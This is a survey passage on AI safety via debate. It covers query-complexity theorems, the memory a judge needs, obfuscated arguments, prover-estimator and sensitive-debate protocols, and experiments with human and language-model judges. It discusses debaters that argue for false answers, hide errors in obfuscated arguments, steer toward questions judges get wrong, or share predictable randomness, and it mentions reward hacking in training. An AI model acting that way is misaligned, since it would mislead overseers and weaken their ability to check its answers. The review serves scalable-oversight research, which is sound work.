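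### A link to circuit size

Proving that a function has high debate query complexity would also prove that all its circuits are large, because a small circuit gives a debate in which the judge reads few bits. If someone showed that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some function in NP, that function's circuits would need at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give about 5n as the best known lower bound for a function in NP.

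That figure does not apply to circuits with XOR gates. *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021) proves a lower bound of about 3.1n gates for circuits with arbitrary two-input gates. Cross-examination works for these circuits too, so proving that a function needs even log n + 5 bits would imply a bound of 4n gates, which would be an improvement.

According to *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), OpenAI has proved a bound of order n · √(log n), which grows faster than n, but only for E^NP. This larger class allows exponential time and immediate answers to questions in NP, so the result does not settle the question for functions in NP or P.

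### Are 20 queries enough for a million bits?

The number of queries that cross-examination needs depends on the size of the verifier's circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound.

Drucker gives sizes for these circuits. The formula game needs a number of gates proportional to n, and a problem that a machine can decide with S bits of memory needs about S². For a million-bit input, the numbers are as follows:

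| Problem | Gates in the circuit | Bits read |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 999,999 | 23 |
| Formula game, with 10 gates per input bit | 10^7 | 27 |
| Problem that takes n bits of memory | About 10^12 | About 43 |
| Problem that takes n² bits of memory | About 10^24 | About 83 |

The last two rows ignore constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit, but the number of bits still depends on how hard the problem is.

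Functions outside PSPACE/poly can require the verifier to read far more bits. Li and Yang cite a counting argument that almost every function of n input bits needs a circuit with on the order of 2^n/n gates. For 100 input bits, cross-examining such a circuit takes about 97 bits, which saves little over reading the whole input.

Bits are also a poor measure of a human judge's effort. In the parity debate, 20 of the 23 bits form the gate's number, which a person would read as a single instruction, such as "look at step 417,203". The other three are single values, which a person can check with one simple rule. In a debate about whether an experiment was sound, one step might be a page of technical argument that takes an hour to understand.

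Smaller steps are easier to check but make the record longer. A circuit with 10^12 gates gives a record of a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, of which the verifier reads about 43 bits. For 10^24 gates, the record would take up 125 billion terabytes. Debate query complexity does not count the time needed to write the record or the space needed to store it.

### A record that nobody can change

The refuter must not be able to edit the record after the prover has named a gate. Otherwise, in the six-gate example, the refuter could change G2 from 0 to 1. G2 would pass the check, and the error would move to G4, which the verifier does not examine.

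The transcript must also be re-readable, because the verifier learns which gate to check only after the refuter has written all the values.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lets the verifier question several copies of each debater that cannot communicate with each other. This offers some protection without a permanent record, because a copy that has not heard the objection does not know which answer to change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a permanent record and do not list this requirement among their open problems.

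### Finding the faulty step

The players in these theorems have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether logarithmically many queries are still enough for players with limited power.

The cross-examination does not require much computing power. The refuter can calculate all the gate values in time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the prover can find an error by checking each gate against the recorded values. The debate that comes before it is the hard part. In the formula game, for example, no known algorithm finds the winning moves in polynomial time. *How to Avoid Debate* also objects that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of which must be truthful, and this may not be realistic.

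Errors are harder to find when the steps are claims that need human judgement. A debater may then be able to produce an obfuscated argument, which is false and easy to construct but which an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of 99 papers support it.

Suppose a debater says 50 papers support the claim when only 49 do. A single false report changes the outcome, and the opponent may have to check all 50 papers to find it. If the debater says 66 papers do, at least 17 of the reports must be false, so checking one paper at random finds a false report with probability at least 17/66, about 26%.

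If each report depends on further claims in the same way, the numbers of checks multiply. With three levels, the first case takes on the order of 125,000 (50³) checks and the second about 60. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor if there is no better way to break down the claim and the players can learn about human judgement only by asking about individual claims. The judge might still need to examine only one paper, but the honest debater would first have to find it.

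### A judge whose workings everyone knows

To cross-examine a verifier, the refuter has to write down every step of the verifier's computation, so both players and the verifier must know the verifier's circuit, including which gates are connected. For a human judge, the refuter would have to write down everything the judge would think while reading the whole debate, in steps small enough to check one at a time. Nobody has a circuit that describes a person's thinking this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list verifiers whose workings are unknown, such as large language models, as another open problem.

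*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who know only that the verifier belongs to a certain class. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and hear the verdict, but they never learn the true answer. In some cases, opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a constant number of mistakes.

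Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. For every constant d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters can make at most d mistakes if all the verdicts are right, but every learner makes at least a constant times d · k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, a learner can make only slightly more than k mistakes when k labels are wrong and k is large.

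The query-counting theorems assume that the verifier never misreads anything. A judge who misread each bit with probability 1% would read all 23 bits of the parity debate correctly only 79% of the time. One wrong bit in the gate's number would make the judge check a different gate, which might well be correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how the count changes if the verifier has to ask people about their values, and whether debates between real language models need only logarithmically many queries.

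## What AI debate protocols ask a judge to remember

*AI safety via debate* proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

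The theoretical support for the proposal is a theorem that an idealised judge running in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

### A judge who sees the whole debate

The proof alternates "there is" and "for every" just as the formula game does, with a polynomial-time algorithm as the judge. This algorithm receives all the statements together, so the theorem assumes a judge who has read the whole debate and can consult any part of it.

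Some debates need less memory. In one of the paper's examples, the prover suggests a holiday in Alaska and the refuter suggests Bali. The prover objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the refuter answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debate ends there, the judge has to check one fact about passports and remember which debater that fact favours. But a prover who suddenly switches to Hawaii should lose, and the judge can enforce that rule only by remembering that the prover first said Alaska.

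Another example is counting primes. Suppose the prover claims that there are 7 primes below 16, although there are only 6. In each round, the prover splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the refuter disputes one of them:

| Range | Prover's count | Counts for the two halves | Refuter disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
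| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is not prime and rejects. In each round, the judge checks that the two counts add up to the previous one, and can then forget everything except the disputed half. For numbers with up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes 1,000 rounds and about a million bits, but the judge needs only a few thousand bits of memory. That is still much more than the few pointers that a verifier with logarithmic memory can store.

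*AI safety via debate* also considers a person who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. The theorem still holds for such a judge if each statement can be polynomially long. For example, each statement can repeat all the earlier moves and add a new one. The judge then compares each statement with the one before and evaluates the last. This judge can forget old statements but needs enough memory for very long ones, so the method does not help a judge who can store only O(log n) bits. The paper warns that people may make more mistakes when they judge this way.

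### One step of a long computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits the honest debater to polynomial time. The debated computation can include questions to people, such as whether one clause of a contract contradicts another. The paper's motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma in such a document can cost millions, but experts cannot read every draft in full.

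The first protocol is the midpoint debate from the section on verifiers without coins. If the computation takes T steps and uses memory S, the judge checks about log T configurations of size S and then a single step, which may require one human judgement. For a million steps and a memory of 1,000 symbols, the judge reads about 20 configurations, or 20,000 symbols.

A computation that keeps all its drafts and notes may use nearly as many symbols of memory as it takes steps. If it uses a million symbols and takes a million steps, the judge would have to read about 20 million symbols, more than a full record of what the computation wrote. The paper gives the judge's running time but not the memory required. The order of the messages suggests that the judge needs room for about three configurations at a time, those at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. In the grid debate, the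 judge would need room for only a few pointers and one question to a person, but the debate could take a million rounds instead of 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination to show that logarithmically many bits are enough. Cross-examination removes the dependence on S because the judge reads only what the disputed step uses. If a question to a person has length l, the judge's time is O(l · log T), and the number of human judgements is constant. The judge has to think about only one step, but the debate needs a record that the judge can search.

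### When people disagree about a step

People may answer the same question differently, so another protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has the prover state the probability of each answer. In a debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, the prover might exclude a study because it has a clear flaw, and state that a person would see that flaw with probability ¾. If the refuter objects, the judge asks many people the question and compares their answers with the stated probability.

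If the refuter doesn't object, a random number decides which answer the computation uses. Each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the computation continues as if a person had seen the flaw. The result is uniformly random as long as one debater chooses its number at random and independently of the other.

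The number of human judgements is proportional to K², where K measures how strongly the final result depends on the individual answers. If the probability of every individual answer shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by at most K points. The number of judgements does not grow with the length of the computation, but with the constants in the written protocol it is about 20 million even for K = 1, because the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability.

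### Estimating instead of refuting

These protocols require the prover to write out or carry out an argument in enough detail for a person to check every step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues let the debaters examine only part of the argument. They first proposed the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem.

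The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, but the prover claims that it is prime. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so the refuter knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one.

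Here the refuter only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, say 90%. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Since the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the refuter can give each new claim a probability of 99%, which is probably off by only 1 percentage point. The prover's score depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

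In each round, the protocol draws answers from the refuter's estimates and scores how well they fit the previous round's estimate. A person answers one question, in the last round. Between rounds, the judge needs to remember only the current claim, its estimated probability and the running score, and software can store all three.

Each debate needs only one human judgement, but settling a question can take many debates. The protocol requires a limit ρ on how sensitive the argument is to errors, so that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. With d levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. If scores vary by about 1 from one debate to the next, distinguishing this average from zero takes on the order of 256², or about 65,000, debates. The protection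 against false answers also holds only on average over many questions.

### Sampling a sub-claim

The protocol by Li and colleagues protects against false answers to each individual question. The prover divides its claim into sub-claims and answers each one. The refuter first checks whether the argument's sensitivity to errors exceeds the same limit ρ. If it does, the prover loses. Otherwise, the refuter picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities computed from the prover's answers, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. A person judges the final sub-claim.

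With ρ = 4 and three levels of 99 sub-claims per split, a prover with a false answer loses each run with probability at least 1/64. After 293 runs, the chance that it has never lost is below 1%. This takes 293 human judgements, although the full tree has about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

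These figures count only judgements about the claims at the bottom. The protocol also assumes that a simple algorithm, agreed in advance, can check whether the sub-claims settle the original claim. If a person had to confirm this at every level, the 293 runs would require another 879 judgements.

The refuter does not have to know which sub-claim is false, so software could calculate the probabilities and draw the samples. This would give an interactive proof with public coins and no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* also uses a single prover. One of its protocols requires that a small fraction of wrong human answers cannot change the result, and Li and colleagues show that for a single split, this requirement is a special case of low sensitivity.

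### The requirements compared

The second and fourth columns of this table are inferred from the order of each protocol's messages, because the papers mostly measure time and human judgements rather than memory.

| Protocol | What the judge holds in mind | Human judgements | Record | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | In general, the whole debate | One verdict | Full transcript | None |
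| Doubly-efficient, midpoints | About three configurations | A constant number | Disputed stretch only | None |
| Doubly-efficient, cross-examination | One step and what it uses | A constant number | Full computation | None |
| Doubly-efficient, uncertain answers | One step, its probability and a tally of answers | Order of K² | Full computation | Debaters draw numbers jointly; judge samples people's answers |
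| Prover-estimator | One claim, its probability and the score | One per debate | Current round only | Trusted source draws them after the estimates |
| Sensitive debate | One claim and the prover's answer | One per run, with order of ρ^d · log n runs | Current round only | Refuter draws them after the prover's answers |

None of these protocols relies on the judge keeping secrets, including the hidden coin flips that make verifiers with little memory much more powerful. The debaters may see each random choice once they have committed to the statements it tests.

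### A judge who forgets

The earlier theorems are about machines, so applying them to a forgetful judge is an extrapolation. Suppose a judge can look up any part of the question but can remember only O(log n) bits of the debate. Without a record or coins, such a judge can decide only questions in P. Adding a searchable record or O(log n) hidden coins restores the judge's ability to decide all questions in PSPACE. Coins that both debaters see are not known to help, and they cannot let the judge decide questions outside NP.

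In a debate about a contract with 1,000 defined terms, the prover might say early on that "delivery" means dispatch and later use it to mean arrival. If the refuter objects, a judge who has forgotten the earlier statement cannot tell whether the objection is right, as in the formula game. If the debate is recorded, the refuter can point to both passages.

A judge who instead spot-checked one secretly chosen term per debate would need about 4,600 debates to have a 99% chance of catching a prover who changes one definition each time. Fingerprints would work much better, but they require exact wording and arithmetic that only software could do reliably. That software could simply store the debate, since 100,000 words take up less than a megabyte. For human judges, a record is therefore usually more practical than secret checks.

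Losing PSPACE may also matter less than it seems, because debaters who run in polynomial time cannot be expected to find the winning moves for all of PSPACE, and *AI safety via debate* presents its theorem only as an analogy. The computations in doubly-efficient debate take polynomial time. A judge with a few pointers and room for one question to a person can therefore check them without a record by using the grid debate, which is much longer.

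### How people differ from small machines

P and PSPACE describe how problems behave as the input grows, but a real debate has a fixed length. In the formula game, a judge without a record can store the value of every variable. With a record, the judge might need six pointers:

| Variables | Memory for all values | Memory for six pointers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 60 bits |
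| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 120 bits |

With 30 variables, the record saves no memory, so the theorems don't give a length at which a human judge would start to fail.

People also differ from small-memory verifiers in what they remember. A person may recall the gist of an hour's argument but forget a six-digit reference number, whereas a verifier with logarithmic memory stores the number exactly and has no equivalent of gist. Background knowledge can help a person notice an implausible claim that a small machine would have to check symbol by symbol, but it can also mislead. *AI safety via debate* describes belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

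In other cases, the judge may not know enough to understand the disputed step. The paper describes a hypothetical debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to this inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A person who knows none of these terms could still check the logic. But the paper says readers will probably feel uneasy about this, and that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

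It suggests asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still changing their minds when the debate ends, the debate has not worked. A judge who remembered only the latest statement would probably show this pattern, although two equally persuasive debaters could also cause it.

A judge with a perfect record of the debate can still misjudge a single step. In cross-examination, the verdict depends on one step, so a judge who gets 10% of such steps wrong gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. A majority vote of three such judges is wrong only 2.8% of the time if they err independently, but voting does not help if they share the same bias.

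Protocols with many runs can be more fragile when the judge makes mistakes. In the example with 293 runs, a judge who errs 1% of the time would let an honest prover through all the runs only about 5% of the time. It would be better to count losses than to require the prover to win every run. An honest prover would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so about 1,500 runs would usually be enough to tell them apart. This assumes that the judge's errors are random, but debaters may steer towards questions that the judge tends to get wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists judges who give wrong answers to some subset of questions as an open problem.

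Random checks also fail if the debaters can predict them. A person trying to choose statements at random may favour the most striking ones, and debaters trained on that person's verdicts could learn the pattern. If the judge only ever notes down 100 of 1,000 statements, a debater who knows which 100 they are can safely change any of the others. Software can choose the statements instead, provided the debaters cannot see its choices.

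Similarly, if the debaters draw the random numbers themselves and both are copies of the same language model, they may favour the same numbers, which would make the sum predictable. The version of the doubly-efficient protocol that its designers verified in Lean, a proof-checking program, uses an outside source of randomness.

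## Experiments with judges who have limited time and access

In most experiments on debate, people or language models judge questions about stories that they don't have time or permission to read. The experiments measure how well judges perform when they see only a small part of the evidence, and whether a longer debate helps them. They don't test the theorems, which assume debaters who play perfectly, because the debaters are hired writers, student debaters or language models. The debates are also short, usually about 1,000 words or less, so judges can go back over the arguments, and none of the studies compared judges who had a record with judges who didn't.

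### Ninety seconds with a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 194 crowdworkers to answer questions from the QuALITY dataset about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the worker chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

The worker could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. Two arguments appeared next to it, one for each answer. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Clicking on an excerpt opened the story at that point. Then everything disappeared, and the worker had another 30 seconds to choose.

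Other workers saw the story with the excerpts but no arguments, or the story alone. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments, so adding the arguments to the excerpts did not help.

In pilot rounds, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy. Even the longest limit was a tenth of the 20 minutes it takes to read one of these stories at 250 words a minute, so this result doesn't show that time is unimportant.

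The arguments in this study did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. They used 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, who could also abstain:

| What the judges saw besides the story | Correct at first | Correct after the second turn |
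|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded abstention more strongly, judges were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them after the second turn, and wrong about 13% of the time in both cases. The arguments didn't help, possibly because reading them left judges less time for the story.

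### Judges who see only quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge who was not allowed to read it. Each statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 of quotation. The interface highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word and listed them next to the debate in story order.

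The judge commented after each round and decided when to stop. Each extra round lowered the judge's score slightly. To make up for this penalty, a judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 80% would have to raise it to about 83%.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 made poor use of the story, since 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

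The human debates were also shorter, lasting 2.7 rounds on average and revealing 3.5% of the story, while consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. For a story of average length, that is about 970 characters in a debate and 1,600 in a consultancy. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible if an informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence. They did not compare stories of different lengths, so these figures cannot show whether the amount a judge must read grows only logarithmically with story length, as the theory predicts for ideal debaters.

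Some of the wrong verdicts came from lapses of attention. Judges were wrong in about 25 of the human debates, and Michael and colleagues looked for the causes, allowing more than one per debate:

- In 46%, the debater with the correct answer failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other.
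- In 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides.

These judges had the whole debate on the screen, so a record alone did not prevent such mistakes. The categories do not separate judges who forgot an argument from those who never took it in. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after they change their minds.

### Quotations that software has checked

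*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of questions. Debates had three rounds and, like consultancies, a total limit of 900 words. Software marked a quotation as verified only if its words exactly matched the story. The judges could not see the story and knew to trust only verified quotations. The 21 human judges each answered 47 questions over four weeks.

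| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions after each round.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations helped a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Without checked quotations, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

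A checked quotation works much like looking something up in a record. The debater points to a passage in the input, software confirms that it is there, and the judge reads a sentence or two instead of thousands of words. The judge is looking up part of the input, though, not part of the debate. The verifiers in the theorems on query counting can read any part of the input they choose, whereas these judges saw only what a debater decided to quote.

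A genuine quotation can also mislead if the next sentence changes its meaning. In a debate, the opponent can quote that sentence, but in a consultancy the judge has to get it from the consultant who is hiding it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to obtain key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The check helps only if the judge takes its result into account. Khan and colleagues report that language models sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to trust them.

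### When there is nothing to look up

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments to nine tasks of 128 questions each. All the judges were language models, and most were weaker than the debaters. The debates had three rounds, and each statement could be up to 150 words long.

On three of the tasks, the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see, and software checked their quotations. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and all but the weakest judge, Gemma7B, did better than when they answered without help. Judges who could read the source did best. On the other tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters but usually less ability. Debate still beat consultancy on the text-only tasks, but it gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and Gemma7B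 did worse after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge had access to the complete debate but chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in two of these the judge overlooked part of the question.

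*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, so the debaters had no story to quote from. Each side made three statements of at most 100 words, a limit intended to hold the judges' attention. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

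Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancies with the same number of rounds, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy after debates was far below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments, but the difference cannot be attributed to the missing quotations, because the questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed.

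Debates of the same length had mixed effects on language models that had not been told what to believe. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. A judge that is too weak may therefore lose accuracy even in a debate of 600 words.

### Whether more rounds help

Ideal debaters can in theory settle harder questions with more rounds, but extra rounds have rarely helped in experiments on reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a separate model for one-turn debates and found that judges were equally accurate with one turn and two.

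Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo was about equally accurate as a judge however long the debate, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. This suggests that weak judges lose more from having extra text to weigh than they gain from the extra replies. In consultancies, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, partly because consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions.

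Longer text can also influence the verdict directly. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, longer arguments won more often when a language model was the judge. The effect was smaller for human judges in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, where every 10 additional words made a judge about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the argument supported. Without a word limit, a debater could gain an advantage just by writing more.

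More recent experiments with language models as judges have found different best lengths for a debate. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures accuracy by κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With Qwen3-14B, most of the gain came from the first round, which raised κ from 0.57 without a debate to 0.70. After three rounds κ was 0.73, and after five it was 0.72.

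*When to Trust Context* (2025) studies debates about whether a model should rely on information that may be false. Average scores fell as the debates grew longer:

| Model | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 24.7 |

The proposed explanation is that the judge accepts subtle misinformation when trying to reconcile the two sides. In *MADRAG* (2026), where models debate the score an essay deserves, a second round also sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. These tasks differ from choosing between two answers about a story, so the results do not establish a best number of rounds for debate in general.

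Of these studies, only the self-play study used models trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues note that extra rounds might be more useful if training taught debaters to attack their opponent's earlier claims. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It trains models using a judge model's verdicts as the reward, and compares three formats: one debater's statement alone, the statement followed by the opponent's reply, and both followed by a rebuttal from the first debater.

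When the judge was weakened so that it could not solve the problems alone, each added statement helped it remain reliable during training and also improved the trained model's accuracy. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary experiments showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal for the standard judge.

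This may be consistent with the seemingly conflicting result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which became less accurate in longer debates, because the rebuttal added only one statement and the debaters were learning from the verdicts. A weak judge may benefit from one targeted reply but still lose track when two untrained debaters continue for six rounds.

### More judges instead of more debate

Giving a debate to several judges is another way to use more human time. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four people discuss a debate for 3 to 10 minutes after judging it separately. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

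Combining separate verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' answers and took majority votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Khan and colleagues took the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same debate, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Using more than three verdicts brought no further gain.
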